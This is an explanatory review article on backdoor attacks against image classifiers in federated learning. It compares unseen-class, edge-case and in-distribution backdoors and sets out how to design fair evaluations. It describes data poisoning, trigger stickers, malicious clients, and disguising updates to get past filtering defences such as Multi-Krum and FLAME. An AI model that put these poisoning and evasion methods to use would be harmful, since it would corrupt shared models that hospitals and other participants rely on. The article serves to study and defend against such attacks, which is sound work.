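# Out-of-Distribution Backdoors on Unseen Classes, Compared with In-Distribution Backdoors

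## How classifiers, backdoors and federated learning work

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model performs normally on most inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output on certain others. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture.

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) describes two backdoors that make a model mislabel dogs. In one experiment, the honest training data included correctly labelled photographs of dogs, and the attacker made the finished model label dogs as trucks. In the other, Neves removed all photographs of dogs from the honest training data. Only the attacker trained on dogs, under the label "cat", and the finished model labelled dogs as cats.

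Dogs-to-trucks is an in-distribution backdoor because the honest data contain dogs. Dogs-to-cats is an out-of-distribution backdoor because dogs are an unseen class there, missing from both the honest data and the model's list of labels. Edge-case backdoors, which act on rare members of a known class, fall between the two. With no defence in place, each backdoor at its peak made the model assign the attacker's label to more than nine in ten of the test photographs of dogs. The result for cats is harder to interpret, because a classifier with no label for dogs must assign them another label, and "cat" is a plausible one even without an attack.

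### A fixed list of labels

Both experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The classes do not overlap, and some objects fit none of them. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither. A classifier trained on these classes will still give a photograph of a pickup one of the ten labels.

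The reason lies in the last step of the computation. The network turns the pixels of an image into one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores for $N$ labels are $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the probability of label $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{v_k}}$$

These probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The formula has no term for "none of these". The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability, as *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) states.

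Suppose a classifier has only three labels, cat, truck and ship, and gives a photograph of a dog the scores 2, 0 and −1. Softmax takes the exponentials of the scores, 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and divides each by their sum. The resulting probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier answers "cat". If the photograph fit all three labels far worse and every score were ten points lower, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 84% is the probability that the picture shows a cat, assuming that it shows a cat, a truck or a ship. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising unknown classes, writes the output of an ordinary classifier in this conditional form, as $p(y \mid x, y \in \mathcal{C})$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of known classes.

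*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes a network with a thousand labels that classified a picture of rocks as "baseball" and a picture of an unfamiliar fish as "hammerhead shark". Bendale and Boult found that rejecting images whose top probability is low helps somewhat, but that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every label. A developer can also add an "other" label, but can train it on only some of the irrelevant classes.

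A plain classifier therefore needs an extra part to give a real "unknown" answer. In *SmoothOperator*'s formulation, the system computes a separate score $S(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $\theta$. It returns the most probable known label if $S(x) \geq \theta$ and "unknown" otherwise.

This weakness exists even without an attacker. Neves took the idea of the unseen-class backdoor from a crash in which a Tesla sped up and hit a camel on a highway. One hypothesis is that the driving software had no camels in its training data and happened to treat the animal as a cloud of sand. An attacker can cause such errors reliably and choose which wrong label the model gives.

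### Backdoors, with and without a trigger

The best-known backdoor involves a sticker on a stop sign. Gu and colleagues built a detector for US traffic signs that sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made versions of the training images with a small picture at the bottom of the sign, gave the altered stop signs the label "speed limit", and trained the detector on the result. When the picture was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, the detector labelled 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. A bomb and a flower worked slightly better, at 94.2% and 93.7%. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

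In this experiment, the sticker is the *trigger*, a pattern added to an input to activate a backdoor. The altered images are *poisoned examples*, which are training examples that the attacker supplies, usually with a false label. "Speed limit" is the *target label*, the known class that the attacker wants the model to predict.

On signs without a sticker, the detector with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained without a backdoor. According to *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), the attacker wants the model to do well on unaltered inputs and produce the malicious behaviour on altered ones. An owner who tests a model only on ordinary images therefore does not test for the malicious behaviour. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues planted 90 single-pixel backdoors, one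 for each pairing of a digit with a wrong label. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines backdoor poisoning by a particular pattern or trigger in the inputs that the model gets wrong, as in the sticker case. This definition leaves out both dog experiments, in which an ordinary photograph of a dog is enough. *BadNets* gives a wider formal definition that works better here. The attacker picks a property that any input either has or lacks. For inputs with the property, the backdoored model outputs a label that the attacker chose and that differs from the one an honestly trained model would give. "Has a yellow sticker" and "shows a dog" are both such properties.

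Comparing a backdoored model with an honestly trained one matters more for unseen classes than in the sticker case, where hardly any honestly trained detector would classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If an honestly trained model already labels a particular photograph of a dog as a cat, the attacker has changed nothing for that photograph, and a raw attack accuracy that counts it as a success overstates the attack's effect.

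Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, describe unseen-class images as both poisoned examples and triggers. If "trigger" means only an added pattern, these backdoors have none. Xu and colleagues point out that a road crew can remove a patch from a stop sign during routine maintenance. Their examples of unseen-class images for a traffic-sign classifier, however, are trees and house numbers, which belong at the roadside and arouse no suspicion.

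### One round of federated learning

A backdoor can enter a model through its training data, through the training code or through direct changes to the model's internal numbers. Neves and Xu and colleagues both worked in federated learning, a way of training one shared model on data that many parties hold separately. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google with mobile phones in mind. Phones contain photographs and typed messages that would make good training data, and much of that material is private. In federated learning it stays on the phone. The participants are called clients, a central server coordinates them, and training goes in rounds:

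1. The server picks a set of clients and sends each one the current shared model. With phones this is a small sample, such as 10 out of 1,000. When the clients are a few hospitals or banks, all of them usually take part in every round.
2. Each client trains its copy of the model on its own data.
3. Each client subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is the *client update*, and the client sends it to the server.
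4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model. The next round starts from there.

If $G_r$ is the shared model at the start of round $r$ and $U_i$ is the update from client $i$, then for $n$ clients

$$G_{r+1} = G_r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i$$

McMahan and colleagues originally gave more weight to clients with more data. They used the factor $m_i/m$ instead of $1/n$, where $m_i$ is the number of training examples on client $i$ and $m$ is the total across the clients.

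A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and the server does the same arithmetic for each of them. Take a single weight that stands at 0.50 when the round begins, and three clients:

| Client | Weight after local training | Update | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | +0.04 | 600 |
| B | 0.52 | +0.02 | 300 |
| C | 0.80 | +0.30 | 100 |

The plain average of the three updates is 0.36 / 3 = 0.12, so the shared weight moves to 0.62. Weighting each update by its client's share of the data gives 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06, so the shared weight moves to 0.56.

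Suppose the attacker controls client C. C's proposed change of 0.30 contributes 0.10 to the shared model under the plain average and 0.03 under the weighted one. With ten clients in the round, the plain average would also reduce the contribution to 0.03. One malicious client that sends an update of ordinary size therefore shifts the model only a little in any one round, and the attackers in Neves's experiments built up their backdoors over many rounds. The weighted average looks safer in this example only because C truthfully reported having 100 examples. Neves uses the plain average and notes that under the original, weighted formula a malicious client could claim more data than it has.

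Averaging the weights of separately trained networks does not always produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit-reading networks, training the two networks in each pair on separate sets of 600 images. When the two started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss (a measure of error) on the full training set than either original network. Sending every client the same model at the start of a round gives them this common starting point.

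### What the server can see

The server has the shared model and the updates, but no images or labels. For one of the small digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues used, an update is a list of 1,663,370 numbers, and the server can't tell directly from that list which images produced it.

Federated learning is designed to keep clients' data out of the server's reach, so the server operator cannot ask to inspect it. A data-protection briefing from the European Union (2025) lists hospitals as a leading use. Medical records have special legal protection, and one hospital may have too few patients with a given disease to train a model alone. Federated learning made it possible to train on brain-tumour data from several institutions when no single location held enough. The briefing also warns that updates can leak sensitive information to someone who analyses them. This leakage threatens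 privacy, but it is far from enough to let a server check whether a client's photographs are labelled correctly.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes secure aggregation, a cryptographic method some systems use to mask each update before it leaves the client. The server can then compute the combined result without seeing any individual update, so defences that filter out suspicious updates one at a time cannot inspect them.

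An attacker inside the system also has limits. Goldblum and colleagues note that it may have complete control over its own data, labels and updates, but it sees only a small part of the total training data. It can still label its own dogs as cats without access to other clients' photographs. The server is at a greater disadvantage because it cannot see any client's data. Many defences against poisoned examples find and remove them from the training set, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, explains that these defences do not carry over directly because they need the clients' data or similar data. If the server could inspect the attacker's photographs, it would probably detect an out-of-distribution backdoor, since many of them show animals that are not on the label list.

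An attacker who controls a client can use data poisoning or direct tampering. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples or labels that the client trains on, which changes its update. In direct tampering, the attacker alters the update itself and can ignore the normal training procedure. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats data poisoning as a special case of tampering because poisoned data always alter what the client sends. It remains unclear how much of what tampering can do is also possible with poisoned data alone.

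## Deciding which kind of backdoor it is

A tester who finds that a model labels dogs as cats needs to know what the honest participants trained on to tell whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which kind. Neves sorts backdoors into three kinds by how the attacked inputs relate to the honest training data. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of known classes and $l^b$ the target label, which belongs to one of them. In all three kinds, the attacker trains on examples with the false label $l^b$ and adds nothing to the images.

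- **In-distribution.** The attacked inputs come from a class $C_t \in \mathcal{C}$, and honest clients may hold correctly labelled examples of it. Dogs-to-trucks is the CIFAR-10 case. In CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, Neves made a model label beds as couches.
- **Edge-case.** The inputs also come from a class in $\mathcal{C}$, but they have features that make them rare in the honest data or absent from it. An unattacked model would normally classify them correctly. Neves's example is photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacked model labels as trucks while it still recognises other planes.
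- **Out-of-distribution.** The inputs come from a class $C_z \notin \mathcal{C}$. Dogs-to-cats is the CIFAR-10 case. In CIFAR-100, Neves removed camels from the honest data, and the target label was "cloud".

In the out-of-distribution case, dogs are "unseen" only by the honest participants. The attacker trains on dogs, so the finished model has learned from them.

An edge-case input has a correct answer on the model's label list, but an unseen-class input does not. For example, a Southwest plane can be correctly labelled "airplane", while a dog has no right label in a model without a "dog" label, however well the model generalises. Xu and colleagues use this difference to separate their attack from edge-case attacks. They argue that rare members of a known class still belong to the main task, so a good model may classify them correctly and weaken the backdoor. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark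 for backdoor attacks in federated learning, describes edge-case attacks as using "rare or out-of-distribution samples as triggers", which blurs this distinction.

### Rare inputs and impossible ones

The formal definition of an edge case comes from Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*. Let $P_X$ be the probability distribution of the inputs. A set of labelled examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}$ is a *p-edge-case* set if

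$$P_X(x) \leq p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}},$$

for some small $p > 0$. The definition puts no condition on the label $y$, which may be true or false.

Nobody knows $P_X$ for photographs, so researchers have to estimate it. Wang and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary handwritten digits and recorded the outputs of its next-to-last layer. They fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, one per class, to those outputs and used it to estimate how probable a new image was. Digits from old Swedish church records scored much lower than ordinary test digits. The attack used the sevens from those records, labeled "1".

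An input missing from a dataset can still occur in practice. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, yet Wang and colleagues count them as in-distribution data because an airplane classifier could easily be given a picture of one. Being an edge case is also a matter of degree. In five image and text tasks, the researchers gave honest clients first half and then 90% of the edge-case examples, correctly labeled. The attack weakened as the honest share grew, but it was still fairly strong at half. If enough honest clients hold Southwest planes, the planes stop being an edge case and the backdoor becomes an in-distribution one.

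Wang and colleagues left out inputs that the distribution never produces ($p = 0$) because they considered them easier to detect than rare ones. Neves takes nearly the opposite view and calls the unseen-class backdoor "probably the most stealthy" of the three, since developers do not consider examples of the missing class.

Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "detect". Wang and colleagues cite work by Liang and co-authors on out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether each input to a trained classifier is familiar. Neves is thinking of a developer whose test set has no dogs in it. Both can be right. An input detector might flag a dog, but only if somebody runs it on dogs, and in federated learning the server never sees the attacker's photographs.

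The distance between the unseen class and the known ones may explain much of the rest. Dogs are a near unseen class for a model trained on cats, while handwritten digits are a far one for a model trained on animals and vehicles. Strictly, both have zero probability in the honest data. But an estimate like the one for the church-record digits depends on what the network has learned to recognise, so it would probably place dogs close to cats and digits far from every known class.

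The experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it. Xu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with handwritten digits and tested two defences that filter client updates, Multi-Krum and FLAME. Against the plain form of the attack, these defences accepted only 5.5% and 4.5% of the malicious updates, respectively. Neves's attack, which aimed to make a model trained on the same dataset label dogs as cats, reached about 91% accuracy against each defence. But Neves designed the attack to make malicious updates resemble honest ones, and Xu and colleagues also got their digits past both defences once they disguised the updates. Because dogs look like cats, the model would also have labelled some dogs "cat" without an attack. Settling the question would require testing near and far classes with the same attack and counting how many malicious updates each defence accepts.

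### Conflicting uses of "in-distribution"

Xu and colleagues call a backdoor "in-distribution" when the attacker adds a trigger to images from the main task. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, an object or faint noise. Their standard case is the sticker on the stop sign. Neves uses the same term for flipped labels on unaltered images, and the sticker fits none of Neves's three kinds of backdoor.

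The meaning of "out-of-distribution" also varies. Xu and colleagues use it for data entirely unrelated to the main task, a definition that fits digits but hardly fits dogs when the model classifies cats. Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, use the term more broadly and count a horse as out-of-distribution for a classifier of cats and dogs.

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, apply the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" to the trigger. They trained a model to recognise hair colour and edited sunglasses into photographs of faces as the trigger. They call this trigger in-distribution because people in ordinary photographs wear sunglasses. A square pasted into the corner of a picture is out-of-distribution in their usage, even when the picture shows a known class.

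| Attack | Neves | Xu and colleagues | Herath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dogs to "truck", with dogs in the honest data | In-distribution | Not covered | Not covered |
| Known class with a square in the corner | Not covered | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
| Known class with sunglasses edited in | Not covered | In-distribution | In-distribution |
| Handwritten digits to an animal or vehicle label | Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Not covered |

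The conflict disappears if "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" describe only the class of the input, with the trigger noted separately. The stickered stop sign and dogs-to-trucks are then both in-distribution backdoors, but only the first has a trigger. This difference matters when comparing results, because an "in-distribution" attack accuracy, as Xu and colleagues use the term, is measured on altered images, while Neves's is measured on ordinary photographs of dogs.

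The term "semantic" is also ambiguous. Neves gives "semantic backdoor" as another name for an edge-case backdoor, while Herath and colleagues use "semantic" to describe a trigger that looks like a natural part of the scene.

### Whether label flipping is a backdoor

Neves notes that the in-distribution kind is also known as label flipping, and many researchers would not call label flipping a backdoor. *GShield* (2025), a paper on defending federated learning, lists the two as separate kinds of poisoning and defines a backdoor by a pattern $\Delta$ added to an input $X$:

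$$F(X + \Delta) = y_t$$

Here $F$ is the model and $y_t$ the target label. Dogs-to-trucks has no $\Delta$.

The NIST taxonomy also ties backdoor poisoning to a trigger. It instead places label flipping under availability poisoning, which degrades the whole model and may need a large share of false labels, and targeted poisoning, which changes the answers for a small number of chosen inputs. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats label flipping only as a way to degrade a model. Its experiments on classifying table rows measure label-flipping attacks by the loss of ordinary accuracy and use a separate test set of inputs with the trigger only for the backdoor.

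The distinction matters in practice because flipping a class lowers ordinary test accuracy, which a backdoor is supposed to leave unchanged. Dogs make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a model that labels every dog as a truck loses up to ten percentage points of benign accuracy. Neves acknowledges this loss. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of attacks on federated fine-tuning, tested a flip from "circle" to "donut". With 2.2% of the circle training images relabelled, the model classified 0.6% of circles as donuts, and with 64.3% relabelled it still classified only 12.6% of them as donuts. Ordinary accuracy was 97.64% in the first case and 96.48% in the second. In another label-flipping run, the attack lowered it to 87.92%. Anyone who checked accuracy class by class would notice such a flip.

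Other definitions cover dogs-to-trucks. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes a backdoor as an attack that makes the model misbehave on a selected minority of examples while keeping good accuracy on the others. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) allows a particular label or feature, as well as a modified image, to trigger the behaviour. The wider formal definition by Gu and colleagues also covers this case.

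The most useful test is what the attacker gains. False labels create a backdoor, though a fairly visible one, if they send one chosen class to one chosen label and the other classes still work normally, but not if they lower accuracy generally. There is little such dispute about unseen-class backdoors. The attacker also gives dogs a false label in that case, but the model's own test set has no dogs, so misclassifying them cannot lower benign accuracy.

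An attacker can also use false labels to plant a backdoor with a trigger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines an existing attack called FLIP, which changes labels but no training images, yet produces a model that responds to a trigger. In one dog-to-cat case, FLIP changed 1,500 labels. Of these, 1,416 were on dog images and 1,499 were changed to "cat", so at least 1,415 dog images were relabeled "cat". A tester who looked only at the training data would see a simple dog-to-cat flip and miss the trigger. To identify the backdoor, the tester has to check how the model responds to different inputs.

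NIST also describes a related attack, *subpopulation poisoning*, which targets every member of a group that shares some features. For text and tabular data, the attacker can do this by flipping labels. If the group is a rare part of a known class, the attack closely resembles an edge-case backdoor, although NIST classifies it as targeted poisoning.

### Four attacks that look similar

An attacker can use out-of-distribution images to plant a backdoor that acts on known classes. In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who can download a trained model but has none of its training data. The attacker collects unrelated images, adds a trigger and the target label to some of them, and trains the model further. In classification tasks, the trigger worked on nearly 100% of inputs from the model's real task, while ordinary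 performance fell by about 2%.

Lv and colleagues use unrelated images only to train the backdoor into the model. In the attack by Xu and colleagues, the attacker also shows the model images of the same unrelated kind later. A tester should therefore classify a backdoor by the inputs it acts on, which makes the one planted by Lv and colleagues an in-distribution backdoor with a trigger.

**A trigger can spread to other classes.** Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, added a barely visible pattern to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of automobiles and labelled them "truck". They did this for 50 classifiers, using four altered pixels for half of them and a faint pattern across the whole image for the rest. The classifiers classified automobiles with the pattern as trucks about 97% to 98% of the time.

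The researchers then added each pattern to test images from the eight classes other than automobiles and trucks. The attacker had poisoned none of these classes, but many of the classifiers also labeled a significant share of these images as trucks. Xiang and colleagues call this "collateral damage" and attribute it to the similarity between some of these classes and automobiles.

A class that the attacker left out of the poison is not an unseen class, because the honest training data contained all ten classes. The error also appeared only with the pattern, whereas in an unseen-class backdoor the attacker trains on the class and needs no pattern. Collateral damage can still mislead a tester about which class the attacker chose. The detection method in the same paper sometimes identified the wrong source class, and for every class it wrongly identified, the trigger made the model classify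 more than 88% of images as "truck".

Hu and Pang used an image generator to make cartoon faces that a classifier labelled as airplanes, even though nobody had tampered with the classifier's training. Their method adjusts the generator's input until the classifier gives the chosen label. It succeeded more than 97% of the time on average with full access to the classifier, and at least 62% of the time when the attacker could only submit images and read the outputs.

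An image tuned to fool one classifier may fail on another even if both are clean, so different results from a suspect model and an unattacked one do not prove a backdoor. A tester should use ordinary photographs of the suspected class that nobody selected or adjusted using the suspect model.

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) uses the word "backdoor" for a related attack, which alters inputs to exploit biases that a deployed model already has, without changing its training. This is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because nobody planted the behaviour.

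Some systems have an outlier detector, which decides whether an input belongs to any known class. In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) planted triggers that corrupt this decision. One kind of trigger makes the detector accept an input from outside the known classes, and the other makes it reject an input from a known class even though the classifier still labels that input correctly.

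The damage was measured with AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. On street scenes, the AUC was 84.1% for ordinary inputs and 2.3% for inputs with triggers, so the detector nearly always ranked the altered inputs in the wrong order. A sticker-style backdoor like that of Gu and colleagues lowered the AUC only to 55.3%.

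The attack by Taghavi and Mirzaei comes closest to an unseen-class backdoor, since both can make a system accept an unfamiliar object under a known label. But it needs a trigger, and it is mainly meant to corrupt the choice between "known" and "unknown", which a plain classifier doesn't make. If a system has a detector, the tester should record the detector's decision separately from the classifier's label.

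### Four questions for a suspected backdoor

1. **Who held examples of the class during training?** If many honest clients held ordinary examples, the backdoor is in-distribution. If they held the class but few or no inputs of the attacked sort, it is edge-case. If only the attacker held the class, it may be out-of-distribution. In an experiment, the researcher controls this. In a running federated system, nobody can inspect the clients' data, and the tester has to rely on the label list and on what the clients report.

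2. **Is the class on the label list?** An unseen class is not. Suppose several hospitals train a model whose list includes a rare disease, but only the attacker has scans of it. A correct label exists, so the case is closer to an edge-case backdoor than to an out-of-distribution one, even though no honest hospital trained on the disease.

3. **Did someone alter the input?** The tester should show the model the same input with and without the suspected alteration. If the error needs the alteration, there may be a trigger, and the tester should try it on several classes in case it has spread. The trigger does not change the answers about the class. An error on unaltered photographs points to one of Neves's three kinds or to an ordinary mistake.

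4. **Does an unattacked model make the same error?** The comparison model needs the same label list and the same training, without the attacker. For near classes the error may already be common: in several of Neves's unseen-class tasks, more than 60% of the inputs received the target label at the start of the attack. For digits on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found a rate of only 5.86% when they removed every malicious update. If the unattacked model errs just as often, the tester has found a weakness of the classifier but no evidence of a backdoor.

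## Setting up a test with a held-out class

A proper comparison with an unattacked model requires control over every client's training data, which an evaluator has only in a simulation. The evaluator takes a labelled image collection and withholds one class from all the honest clients. A simulated attacker trains on that class under a false label while the server runs the defence under test. The evaluator then shows the finished model new images of the withheld class and counts how many it classifies as the attacker's target label. The result depends a good deal on choices the evaluator makes before training starts.

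### The class and the target label

The evaluator has to remove the held-out class from the honest clients' training images, the label list, the benign test set and any clean images that the server keeps for its defence. If the evaluator removes dogs from the CIFAR-10 training data but leaves them in the benign test set, the model has no "dog" label and gets all 1,000 dogs wrong. Benign accuracy then falls by about ten percentage points for a reason unrelated to the attack.

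The target label matters as much as the unseen class. CIFAR-100 sorts its hundred classes into twenty groups. Camels share a group with cattle and elephants, while clouds are grouped with mountains and sea. When Neves labels camels as "cloud", the unseen class is close to some known classes but far from its target. Dogs labelled "cat" are close to both a known class and the target, and digits given any CIFAR-10 label are far from both. Neves also found that labelling ships as planes was easier than labelling horses as cars. An evaluator should therefore record the distances from the unseen class to its nearest known class and to its target.

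An evaluator could choose pairs using the CIFAR-100 groups. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses these groups to build near test sets, on the assumption that classes in the same group, such as orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips, share high-level features. An evaluator could hold out tulips, then try "rose" as a near target and "keyboard" as a far one.

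CIFAR-10 has no such groups, but the evaluator can use an unattacked model to rank the possible target labels. The model must give each withheld dog image one of the nine remaining labels, so a single unattacked run yields the natural rate for every target. The evaluator can then test the most common label, one from the middle of the ranking, and the least common.

### Who holds which data

The evaluator must divide the known classes among the clients. Neves does this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions, as do Xu and colleagues. The distribution's parameter α sets how uneven the shares are, and a small α gives some clients many cats and hardly any ships. Neves used 0.9. Xu and colleagues used 0.5 by default, went as low as 0.1, and also tested equal shares. This choice can determine whether a defence appears to work. In Xu and colleagues' test with 100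 clients, Multi-Krum stopped the attack only when the shares were equal.

The evaluator also decides how often the attacker takes part. Neves tested a malicious client that joins every attacked round, and a more limited attacker that controls 1% or 3% of the clients and acts only when the server happens to pick them. If the server draws ten clients from 1,000 and 1% are malicious, it picks an average of 0.1 malicious clients per round, or 30 in 300 rounds. Chance matters more when the attacker controls fewer clients. In the most extreme test, the attacker controlled one client in 1,000 for 1,000 rounds, and that client took part about 15 times instead of the expected ten. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a study of backdoors that several clients plant together, recommends reporting the attacker's actual participation as well as its nominal share of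 clients.

The evaluator must keep some images of the unseen class out of all training, including the attacker's. A model that had only memorised the attacker's images would score well on them, but the attacker needs it to mislabel new images of the class too. CIFAR-10 makes this split easy because, if dog is the unseen class, the attacker can use the 5,000 training images of dogs and the evaluator can use the 1,000 test images.

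CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, which makes the measurement coarse. For a true attack accuracy $p$ and $n$ test images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 5 points with 100, so a gap of a few points between two defences on camels may be due to chance.

A defence with adjustable settings also needs separate withheld classes for tuning and for the final test. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which compares methods for recognising classes without any training images of them, separates its classes this way. The evaluator of a backdoor defence could likewise tune it on withheld horse images and test it on withheld dog images.

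### Two published designs

| | Neves | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | CIFAR-10 without dogs; CIFAR-100 without camels | All of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs) |
| Unseen class | Dogs; camels | MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) or SVHN (house numbers) |
| Target label | "Cat" for dogs; "cloud" for camels | One known label for all the imported images |
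| Clients in each round | 10, drawn from 1,000 for CIFAR-10 or 500 for CIFAR-100 | All 20 in the main tests |
| Malicious clients | One in every attacked round, or 1% or 3% of all clients; three per round in tests of defences | 20% or 45%, which is 4 or 9 of the 20 |
| Length of the attack | 300 attacked rounds, then 700 honest ones | Every round |

Neves uses the 700 honest rounds to measure persistence. Accuracy fluctuates as different clients take part, so each persistence figure is an average of five values around the chosen round. Xu and colleagues never stop their malicious clients, so they measure attack accuracy only while the attack continues and cannot tell whether the backdoor would last afterward.

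Neves takes the unseen class from the same collection as the known ones, so the attacker's images match everyone else's in size, colour and general look. A defence therefore can't succeed merely by reacting to a different kind of picture. The drawback is that a near class often has a high natural rate, which makes the attack's added effect harder to see.

Importing a separate dataset has the opposite trade-off. The natural rate for digits on CIFAR-10 is low, so the backdoor accounts for almost all of the attack accuracy. But the images differ in more than their subject. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, classes digits, textures and scenery as far from CIFAR-10 because they differ in both meaning and low-level statistics, and notes that this makes them easier to detect. MNIST images are grey, for example, while CIFAR photographs are in colour. *A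 Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that the performance of one common detection method changed significantly when the imported images were resized or cropped. This evidence is about detectors that examine images, not filters that examine client updates, but training on grey images could also leave traces in an update.

Xu and colleagues found that a defence's success can depend heavily on the imported dataset. On traffic signs, Multi-Krum held attack accuracy to 12% when the attacker used clothing images, but attack accuracy reached 94% when the attacker used house numbers. FLAME also limited the attack with clothing but not with house numbers. An evaluator who had tried only clothing would have thought both defences fairly good. One possible but untested explanation is that house numbers are fairly similar to traffic signs, since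 both are outdoor photographs and many signs carry digits.

A middle option would help separate the effect of a new class from the effect of a new image style. Barz and Denzler (2019) report in *Do We Train on Test Data?* that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes or images, but both come from the same larger collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. An evaluator could keep all ten CIFAR-10 classes and give the attacker images of wolves, roses or pickup trucks from CIFAR-100. A second test could give an honest client correctly labelled grey versions of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. If the defence rejected that client too, it would be reacting to the style.

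An unseen class can overlap with a known one even more than dogs do with cats. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that standard near test sets understate the overlap that a deployed system may face. It proposes "adjacent" sets, in which known and unseen classes share as many features as possible, such as the same face with different expressions. A hospital model would face similar overlap if an unseen disease differed from a known one by a small detail on a scan.

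### Controls

The first control is a run without an attacker. It keeps the same clients, data, random starting weights and order of selection, but the formerly malicious clients train honestly on known classes. This run gives the natural rate and the normal benign accuracy. The evaluator should repeat it with the defence switched on, because a defence can harm the model even when there is no attack. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on backdoor defences do not discuss this. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a defence called RLR lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8% with no attacker present.

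Xu and colleagues add a run in which the server discards every malicious update and keeps every honest one. No real server could do this, but the run shows the best result a filter could achieve. It differs from a run without an attacker because removing the malicious clients also removes their honest data. On CIFAR-100, benign accuracy was 71.1% with no attacker and 66.3% after perfect removal of nine of the 20 clients. A filter that ends at 66% in that setting has therefore not necessarily discarded honest updates.

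A comparison of out-of-distribution and in-distribution backdoors needs to keep the target label fixed. Neves changed both the target label and the honest clients' data between the dogs-to-trucks and dogs-to-cats tests, so either change may explain the difference in results. A cleaner comparison would use "cat" as the target label for dogs in both tests and change only whether the honest clients have dog images and a label for them.

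This kind of confusion has misled researchers before. Earlier work reported that a backdoor becomes stronger when several clients each plant one piece of a trigger, but it compared four attackers holding pieces with one attacker holding the whole trigger, so the number of attackers changed too. Lian and colleagues tested the two changes separately in 875 paired runs. Adding attackers raised attack accuracy by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

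Lian and colleagues ran each configuration with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run, and used a sixth only to choose settings. They advise reporting each seed's result because these attacks often either take hold or fail outright. If three runs reach 95% and two reach 5%, the mean is 59%, which is far from the result of any run. Five seeds are also few. If the defense had no effect, the chance that either the defended or the undefended model would do better in all five pairs is still $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 6.25\%$.

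### When the unseen class is not unseen

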